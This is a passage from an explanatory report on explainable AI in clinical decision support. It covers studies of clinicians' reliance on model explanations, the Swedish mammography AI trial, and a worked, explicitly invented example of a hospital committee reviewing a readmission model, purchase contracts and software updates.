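Without telling the clinicians, He and colleagues then replaced the explanations in ten cases with faulty ones, made by shuffling the facts and their contributions. The benefit, which they scored by combining accuracy and confidence, shrank and in some cases became a loss, especially for the juniors. The test was small, but it suggests that clinicians respond to an explanation's content as well as its presence. Juniors, who gain most from good explanations, may also be the most easily misled by faulty ones.

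Even the normal explanations may not have been faithful to the model. After specialists reviewed early versions, the developers added constraints to exclude reasons that conflicted with medical knowledge. The overlap between the software's top ten reasons and the specialists' own choices rose from 58.6% to 80.6%. The constraints made the explanations more plausible, but if the model had raised a dose for a medically absurd reason, they could have hidden it. Junior clinicians in the experiment chose better doses with these explanations, but this does not show that the explanations would help them recognise a wrong dose.

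### When explanations helped

Ud Din and colleagues found the most consistent benefits for explanations that use examples. In a study of 16 readers, accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9% when the software showed similar past cases. In another, ten clinicians made more accurate diagnoses when they saw arguments for and against a diagnosis than when they saw a single prediction, and their trust better matched the software's reliability. Ud Din and colleagues suggest that these formats work because clinicians have to compare alternatives instead of just looking at a highlighted area.

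That is a reasonable theory, but there is little evidence for it. The largest study cited in favour of examples had 118 participants who were not medical experts, and it compared their understanding, trust and satisfaction. The example-based explanations for gestational age had very mixed effects. In the strep throat experiment, examples did no better than a general statement of the model's performance.

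Several other studies in the review found no benefit or some harm:

- An experiment with 92 radiologists, who made 2,760 decisions about mammograms, found that heat maps did not reduce over-reliance on wrong suggestions. Adding numerical details to the maps did not help either.
- In a study of 28 clinicians diagnosing breast cancer, more detailed explanations led to less accurate diagnoses than the simplest version of the software.
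- Ten clinicians followed the software in 86% of cases even when the researchers had chosen cases that it got wrong.

Nagendran and colleagues' eye-tracking study may help to explain such results, because the doctors looked no longer at explanations when the advice was unsafe.

Clinicians' experience doesn't explain the differences in a simple way. Junior clinicians gained most in the insulin experiment, but specialists gained most from the similar past cases. The tasks, explanations and software quality all varied, and 33 of the 51 studies in the review had ten clinicians or fewer.

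Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, reviewed a wider range of medical work and found similarly mixed results. Of 53 studies that looked at explanations or ways to show uncertainty, 38 reported improved understanding and accuracy, and 22 reported that some formats increased mental effort or led to over-reliance. Some studies reported both benefits and drawbacks.

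Few researchers have repeated the kind of test that Jabbour and colleagues ran. Only six of the 51 imaging studies directly measured whether explanations protect clinicians from wrong predictions. Two found that they did, two found that they left clinicians more vulnerable, one found no effect and one had mixed results. In both studies where explanations helped, the researchers had designed the display specifically to make clinicians reconsider.

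### What clinicians say they need

Interviews can reveal when clinicians want reasons and what they would do with them. For *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses who work in Australian intensive care. The clinicians saw alerts that a patient was about to get worse, each with reasons from two explanation methods that did not fully agree. For one patient, only one method named the vital sign that later triggered the hospital's alarm.

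The conflict mostly did not bother the clinicians as long as the alert was accurate. They would examine the patient anyway, and they were used to different evidence leading to the same conclusion. Seven wanted explanations to be short and optional, and six wanted to know how certain the software was. Three, however, warned that ambiguous reasons could confuse them.

However, Rahman and colleagues used only correct alerts, so their interviews show how clinicians respond to conflicting reasons when the alert is right. At the bedside, clinicians don't yet know whether an alert is right. Conflicting reasons might sometimes be a useful warning, since explanation methods can disagree more when the model's prediction is less certain. Rahman and colleagues recommend further research on cases where the software's prediction conflicts with the clinician's own reasoning.

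Clinicians seem to want an explanation most when the software's prediction conflicts with their own judgment. Wu, Vera and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, showed 16 HIV care providers a prototype that displayed the risk of treatment failure for three patients. One participant would open the explanation only if the software's risk level differed from their own impression. Others wanted to know how the software had calculated the risk before trusting it.

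Many participants also wanted help deciding what to do next. "I need something to intervene on. I don't need a risk assessment," one said. Another hoped to see how much of a patient's risk came from lack of transport, so they could address that first. But such a breakdown would show what contributed to the model's prediction, not what causes treatment failure. The prototype was a fixed display with illustrative risk levels, so testing it could not show whether its advice was any good.

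If clinicians read the reasons for a prediction only when they disagree with it, they will miss errors that they and the software both make. Suppose a patient was recently admitted to another hospital, but the doctor is unaware of the admission and it is missing from the readmission model's data. The model predicts a low risk and the doctor agrees, so the doctor never opens the explanation. Seeing "no recent earlier admission" listed there might have led the doctor to ask the patient about it.

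### Nine infants and a simple graph

The most detailed account of what clinicians ask for is *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues, 2026), a study from Norway. The study followed a team for 18 months as they developed software to predict cerebral palsy, a lasting disorder of movement, from three-minute videos of infants. One researcher spent 73 hours observing clinicians at work.

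The developers expected clinicians to want technical explanations from methods such as SHAP. When the developers asked, the clinicians could not say what they needed. The developers then showed them predictions without explanations and waited for questions. For the second infant, the software gave a risk of 1%, but the clinicians were slightly worried. One asked to see what the model had detected in the video.

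The team had also watched the clinicians settle a disagreement by replaying ten seconds of video until they all saw the same sign. It therefore graphed the predicted risk for each five-second section. Clinicians could replay the sections with a high predicted risk and judge for themselves. They used the graph for the remaining infants and did not ask for details of how the model worked.

The eighth infant was the hardest case, because the software predicted a 76% risk and the clinicians thought the risk was low. "My first thought is: what did I miss?" said one. She watched the video again and did a further assessment of the infant's movements, on which the child did not do very well. The clinicians still saw no clear signs of cerebral palsy, but decided to watch the child more closely.

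The graph therefore prompted a careful second look, which is what an explanation should do when the software and the clinician disagree. But it showed only when the predicted risk was high, not what the model had detected. In a high-risk section of another video, the clinicians noticed a clenched fist. The model might have responded to the fist or to something else.

The study can't show whether the graph improved decisions. The team showed each prediction only after the clinicians had decided on further treatment, and Sporsem and colleagues do not report whether the eighth infant developed cerebral palsy. If the infant did not, the second look led to unnecessary monitoring. The study covered nine infants and a few clinicians, all specialists in this assessment. Less experienced staff might need more help to judge the sections the software flagged.

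### Stated preference and measured effect

Researchers often test an explanation only by asking clinicians for their opinion of it. In *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection*, 11 of 12 cardiologists agreed that a written explanation of a heart tracing "increases trust" in the prediction. These cardiologists, and the ten clinicians who preferred SHAP plots and counterfactuals, rated sample reports, so their answers do not show whether the reports would improve a diagnosis. Strong and colleagues found that 41 of the 57 studies that measured trust relied on what people said about it.

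*Optimal presentation of decision explanations* (Chu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured both doctors' preferences and their performance. In the study, 22 general practitioners diagnosed lung disease with the help of a conversational system. Each doctor saw 40 cases, with explanations in four formats and the system set to make errors more or less often.

| Format | Accuracy | Average time | Trust (1 to 5) | Doctors who preferred it |
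|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highlighted text | 96.4% | 92 seconds | 4.17 | 8 |
| Decision tree | 97.3% | 93 seconds | 4.05 | 5 |
| Flowchart | 95.5% | 106 seconds | 3.53 | 2 |
| Table | 96.8% | 88 seconds | 3.02 | 3 |

The other four doctors had no preference. The differences in accuracy could easily be due to chance, but trust varied by more than a point. Doctors trusted the table least, although it was the quickest format overall and they were about as accurate with it as with the highlighted text. They also found the decision tree less mentally demanding than their favourite. Some said they preferred highlighted text because they already knew it from other conversational systems.

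The doctors' accuracy was so high that no format could improve it much. They chose between only three diagnoses and were right 95.5% of the time even when the system made more errors. They always had an explanation in some format, so the experiment cannot show whether explanations are better than none. It is better evidence about speed and effort, and suggests that a hospital should avoid flowcharts, which were slowest whether or not the system was reliable.

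Clinicians can also misjudge how well they understand an explanation. Ud Din and colleagues cite a study in which 27 ophthalmologists often overestimated their understanding of the software's output. The gestational-age experiment is more encouraging because the clinicians' opinions broadly matched the results, but they formed those opinions only after using the explanations for 65 images.

Preferences are still useful for choosing what to test. Clinicians will not read a format they dislike, and the interviews suggest asking for the clinician's own judgement first, then showing the reasons if the software disagrees. The readmission hospital could compare this design with one that always shows the reasons, using the same planted faults in both. Some of the faults should be likely to mislead both the clinician and the software, such as the missing admission at another hospital, because showing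 reasons only on disagreement would leave those errors undetected.

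## Deciding whether an explanation is good enough

A hospital committee that has the records, the reasons and the test results still has to accept or reject the explanation. It should first decide whether it needs reasons for individual predictions, because some researchers argue that proof of good performance is enough.

### The case for relying on performance

Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote (2023) attributes a consistency argument about AI to the philosopher London (2019) and to Durán and Jongsma. The argument is that doctors accept a drug without knowing its mechanism if good evidence shows that it helps patients, so they should accept an opaque model on equally good evidence. On this view, Rudin's preference for interpretable models harms patients whenever those models are less accurate.

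Supporters can also point out that the pneumonia model's prediction of low risk for patients with asthma was accurate under usual care, and that it was dangerous only for deciding whom to send home, a use that had not been tested.

Ghassemi and colleagues (2021) reached a similar position with a different argument, which Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) summarise in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*. Explanations can help people understand a model in general, but a clinician often cannot tell whether the reasons for one patient make sense, and falls back on intuition. Ghassemi and colleagues would therefore put rigorous validation of the model's performance ahead of case-by-case explanation. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, Ghassemi would still use explanations to audit models for flaws and bias, but warns that advice that seems transparent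 can make people overconfident.

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, add that a post hoc explanation comes from a second program, which may be as opaque as the first. A doctor who cannot inspect the model has no better reason to trust the heat map. They would base trust on reliability instead, and list four kinds of evidence for it:

- checks of the software against known solutions and real data
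- tests of whether the results depend on quirks of the model
- a history of successful and unsuccessful use
- the judgement of experts

Their objection is strong against an untested heat map. It is weaker against the removal test, because anyone can check whether changing an input changes the score, without trusting the program that wrote the explanation. It does not apply to the four-row readmission table, because that table is the model itself.

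Durán and Jongsma also accept that a reliable result does not tell a doctor what to do. If software reliably detects a raised risk of blood infection in a premature baby, one doctor may think it safer to give antibiotics at once, while another may think it safer to wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects.

### What performance leaves open

Unlike aspirin, whose mechanism stays the same, models and the conditions around them change, so a model can be reliable only in some places and for a limited time. In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) imagine software that rates how serious a patient's cancer is. It correctly rates doubtful cases as serious when the patient lives near a toxic factory. If the factory closes five years later and the extra risk disappears, the software may keep rating those cases as serious, and some patients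 will have surgery they do not need.

Véliz and colleagues doubt that it would be enough for a hospital to keep testing the model, because unnecessary surgery is hard to recognise afterwards. They think only a randomised trial would reveal it. A committee that knew the model used home addresses could have asked about the factory as soon as it closed.

The next reply is that an explanation can help the clinician, who has to answer for one patient, judge the software's advice. Cinà and colleagues give the example of an explanation that shows the software treated a laboratory result as harmless when the clinician finds it worrying, which gives the clinician a specific reason to overrule the software. They accept that this works better for medical records than for images because, unlike a pixel, a glucose level means something by itself. In the experiments on reliance, however, explanations only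 sometimes helped clinicians resist wrong advice.

Errors also need to be traced to their source. The readmission team might eventually have noticed from poor accuracy figures that something was wrong, but they found the misread creatinine unit only through the lineage record.

Cinà and colleagues call the choice between validation and explanation a false one. They want every tool to be thoroughly validated and would decide case by case how much explanation to add. Software that speeds up image reconstruction may need none, while software that predicts complications may need a lot.

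Evidence of good performance can replace reasons for individual predictions if it comes from the same version of the software, used in the same way on similar patients, and if someone would still catch the software's mistakes. Even then, the committee needs an account of the data to judge whether the patients were similar and whether leakage inflated the results, as it did for the models that predicted deaths from codes written after discharge.

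### The Swedish mammography trial

Breast screening has some of the best outcome evidence in medical AI. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to screening with or without AI. In the AI group, software helped decide whether one or two radiologists would read each mammogram and helped them detect cancers. In the other group, two radiologists read every mammogram without the software.

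| Result | With software | Without software |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers that screening found (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Women without cancer whom screening cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The last row shows the main outcome, chosen because these cancers include ones that screening missed. The trial aimed to show that the software would not raise their number by more than 20%. The ratio between the groups was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), so the trial met its aim, but it did not show that the software reduced the number of these cancers.

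A similar screening programme would have good grounds to use the same software in the same way, even without a reason for every score, because a radiologist still reads each mammogram and the trial measured the mistakes that matter most.

The trial tested the whole arrangement, so its results cannot separate the benefit of sorting the mammograms from the benefit of helping radiologists detect cancers. It did not compare radiologists with and without explanations. If a woman develops cancer a year after the software gave her a low score, its results do not explain why she got that score.

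The results may not hold elsewhere either. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of studies published from 2015 to 2025, found an average AUROC of about 0.89 for software working alone. But the plausible range for a new setting was 0.73 to 0.96, and neither the studies' age nor their design explained the spread. The review concludes that a new programme has to validate the software locally.

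### Reviewing each claim

Most clinical software has not been tested in a trial like this, so the committee has to examine the explanation itself. *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare*, an editorial from September 2026, recommends that claims about explanations match the evidence. It treats accuracy, medical plausibility, fidelity, users' understanding and benefit to patients as separate properties, so evidence for one does not establish another.

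A committee can apply this rule in six steps.

1. Copy out every claim in the explanation. Include what readers will infer, such as "nothing is missing" when no warning appears.
2. Name the reader of each claim and the decision it affects.
3. Find the evidence.
4. Choose a test that could show the claim to be false, and set the pass mark before running it.
5. Write down what happens to a patient if the claim is wrong and nobody notices.
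6. Accept the claim, reject it, or accept it for a narrower use.

The pass mark should depend on how much harm a wrong claim could do, how long the clinician has, and how easily anyone could check it. A simple formula combines the last two:

unnoticed errors per year = explanations shown × share that are wrong × share of wrong ones that nobody catches

The invented hospital discharges about 4,000 heart failure patients a year. Suppose 2% of their explanations contain a wrong fact, which makes 80 errors a year, and clinicians or patients catch three-quarters of them. The other 20 go unnoticed. If the same explanations came with an urgent alarm and nobody had time to check them, all 80 would go unnoticed, and the error rate would have to fall to 0.5% to bring the number back to 20. If a single error could kill a patient, the rate would have to be lower still.

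A stricter limit on the error rate also requires a larger test. Finding no errors in 150 random cases gives 95% confidence that the true error rate is below about 2%. To show with the same confidence that it is below 0.5%, the team would need about 600 cases with no errors.

The share of errors that people catch is the hardest figure to know. People can check an admission on 3 May by asking the patient, but they can't check at the bedside what a heat map means. Unless the hospital has measured the share, it should assume the share is zero.

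### The readmission software under review

The committee in the example applies these steps to the four-line explanation, the version that other patients' clinicians see, and the main exclusion. It allows up to 2% of patient facts to be wrong. The data team has already repaired the unit fault and rebuilt the risk table, which did not change. All test results are invented.

| Claim | Reader | Evidence | Test and result | If it is wrong | Verdict |
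|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 32 in 100 similar patients return | Clinician | 480 of 1,500 past patients returned | Among 2024 discharges, 155 of 500 returned (31%) | Follow-up goes to the wrong patients | Pass |
| With only one of the two facts, the score would be below 30% | Clinician | Four-row risk table | Team ran all four combinations and the claim held | Clinician misjudges what the offer depends on | Pass |
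| Creatinine was 1.8 mg/dL on 9 June | Clinician | Laboratory result in the log | Team traced 150 values and found no mismatch | Patient gets an unneeded offer or misses a needed one | Pass |
| No recent earlier admission | Clinician and patient | This hospital's register | Of 200 patients asked, 18 had been in another hospital | Patient misses follow-up and no flag appears | **Fail** |
| There are no test data for patients on dialysis | Clinician | Datasheet | Warning appeared for all 150 dialysis records tried | Clinician trusts an untested score | Pass |
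| The team left out patients who died in hospital because they cannot be readmitted | Committee | Query and number removed | Colleague rebuilt the file and got the same number | Model learned from the wrong patients | Pass |

The first test used discharges from before the hospital switched the software on, because successful follow-up after that point would lower the readmission rate and make a sound model look inaccurate. The second test covers every possible patient because the model has only two inputs. A model with 40 inputs would need the removal test on a large sample of patients.

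The fourth claim is faithful to the model, because the model had no earlier admission on file. But the claim is false for 18 of the 200 patients (9%), well above the committee's 2% limit. Each year about 830 patients have raised creatinine and no earlier admission on file. If 9% of them had recently been in another hospital, about 75 patients a year score 16% when they should score 32%, and so miss the offer. The sample was small, so the true number could be between about 50 and 115.

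The team could change the sentence to "No recent earlier admission at this hospital". This would make it true but would not help patients whose low scores nobody looks at. A better fix is for a nurse to ask every patient about admissions to other hospitals and enter the answer before the software runs.

The committee therefore approves the software for adding patients to the follow-up list, but not for ruling anyone out. Until the repair is in place, a clinician has to consider each patient below the threshold. The repair needs its own test because the model was trained on admissions recorded in the register, and patients' memories of their admissions may not match those records.

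The team does not claim that the reasons improve clinicians' decisions, so the table has no row for that claim. If it did, the committee would ask the team to compare decisions made with the score and reasons to decisions made with the score alone.

### What to put in a purchase contract

A neighbouring hospital that bought this software could not reuse the verdict, because its laboratory, register and patients are different. It would need the supplier's help to fill in the table again. The contract matters more in the United States now that the federal requirement for source attributes is about to end.

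The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), whose members include American health systems and technology companies, is one of several organisations that publish material a hospital can use. It offers a free model card. In the first draft, CHAI (2024) asks developers to describe the software's uses, known risks, funding, training data and maintenance plans. They must also describe tests of its usefulness, fairness and safety, and state whether the test patients came from the same population as the training data, a different one or the hospital's own. CHAI's *Applied Model Card* page still describes the current release as a draft, and links to a public registry of completed cards.

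The 2024 card is a good start but would not have revealed the faults in the readmission example. It has no field for units, missing values or the time of prediction. Developers can list heat maps as a "transparency" feature without saying whether they tested the maps for fidelity. The card is also voluntary. CHAI says in slides from January 2026 that suppliers share as much as they can "without compromising IP" (intellectual property).

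The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *AI Third Party Risk Guide* (2026) includes sample contract wording and questions for suppliers. The *Health Care AI Vendor Agreements Checklist* from Epstein Becker Green, an American law firm, recommends specific performance figures instead of broad promises of accuracy, along with a model card, defined validation tests and remedies for failure. Healthcare Innovation's *Collaborative Develops AI Vendor Disclosure Framework* describes the Health AI Partnership's list of what hospitals should request.

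A hospital buying the readmission software could combine these ideas with the lessons of its own table and require:

- a model card for the exact version it is buying, with the reason and patient count for each exclusion and the rule for missing values
- the value, unit, date and source of every input, returned with each score
- the results of all fidelity tests, including failed ones
- a test on the hospital's own past discharges before it pays, with pass marks in numbers
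- access to the full log for an independent auditor, under a confidentiality agreement
- written notice of every update, and the right to keep the old version until the hospital has reviewed the new one
- limits on the supplier's use of patient data for training
- a refund or the right to leave if the software misses its marks

The local test is the hardest to do without. *New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026), a commentary in the medical journal *JAMA*, includes the test in a summary of joint guidance from CHAI and the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals. Under the guidance, hospitals should also request model cards and data on bias.

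Small clinics may not get these terms. Slides published by CHCANYS, an association of community health centres in New York State, list weak bargaining power and small compliance teams among the difficulties its members face. A clinic that can get only one or two of the terms should probably insist on the input values and the notice of updates, because without them it cannot find errors on its own.

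### When an update needs a fresh review

An update can improve a model on average and still make it worse for some patients. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* (Larsen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares versions 1.7 and 2.1 of the same commercial mammography software on 117,709 Norwegian screening examinations. The Swedish trial used version 1.7, and version 2.1 has been available to clinics since December 2024.

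The software scores each examination from 1 to 10, and 10 means high risk.

| Cancers | Scored 10 by old version | Scored 10 by new version | Rose to 10 | Fell from 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found at screening (737) | 642 | 689 | 58 | 11 |
| Diagnosed between screenings (200) | 90 | 89 | 23 | 24 |

The new version was clearly better for cancers found at screening. For those diagnosed between screenings, the totals are almost identical, but the two versions gave different results for 47 of the 200 women. The new version also gave a score of 10 to 963 of the 3,071 women whom radiologists had recalled and found to be healthy, compared with 774 for the old version.

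Radiologists had read these mammograms without the software, so the study does not show that anyone would have missed the cancers whose scores fell. In three of the 11 cases found at screening, both radiologists had at least intermediate suspicion of cancer. But if a programme sent only examinations scored 10 to a second radiologist, these women would lose the second reading after the update. The Swedish results are still relevant to the new version, but they no longer describe exactly the software a clinic would buy.

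CHAI recommends that developers issue a new card when they change the software's uses or directions, when someone discovers a new risk or harmful event, when the main performance figures change significantly, or when they change how they build or train the model. Its examples include adding children to the training data and moving from version 2.0 to 3.0. It advises users to ask for an updated card every year. The American Medical Association's *AI tool evaluation guide* suggests asking whether the supplier has a plan for updates and for telling users about them.

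A new card lists what changed, but the hospital still has to review the change. The hospital also has to watch for changes of its own, which will not appear on any supplier's card.

| Change | What the committee should test again |
|---|---|
| New wording on the screen | Whether each sentence still matches the computed reasons |
| New follow-up threshold | Every statement about what the offer depends on |
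| New laboratory system | Units, dates and traced values |
| Retrained model | Risks, reasons, and every patient whose decision changes |
| New kind of patient, or a new decision | The whole table |

The fourth row is easy to underestimate because retraining a model can change decisions without changing the AUROC. Suppose the team retrains the readmission model and the predicted risk for patients with both facts falls from 32% to 29%, while the other three risks stay the same. The patients keep the same order, so the AUROC does not change. But 29% is below the threshold, so about 500 patients a year lose their offer of follow-up. To catch this, the hospital should run both versions on the same recent discharges and list the patients whose decisions differ. If 500 appear on the list, the committee has to decide whether the new risks are right, and perhaps whether the threshold is still right.

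### How well hospitals carry out reviews

Outsiders can find out whether a hospital has a review process more easily than they can find out whether the process works. In 2026 the Joint Commission launched a voluntary certificate for responsible use of AI, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*. The law firm Hooper Lundy & Bookman (2026) notes that the programme assesses how an organisation governs AI and does not certify individual products. A hospital could therefore hold the certificate and still use software that overlooks admissions to other hospitals.

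Stanford's review of the cancer model found a serious problem with the training data, which shows that a well-staffed team can find such faults, but one success doesn't show how many faults reviewers miss. A hospital could measure this by giving its committee a practice file with ten planted faults, such as a missing unit, an unexplained exclusion and a reason that fails the removal test, and counting how many it finds.
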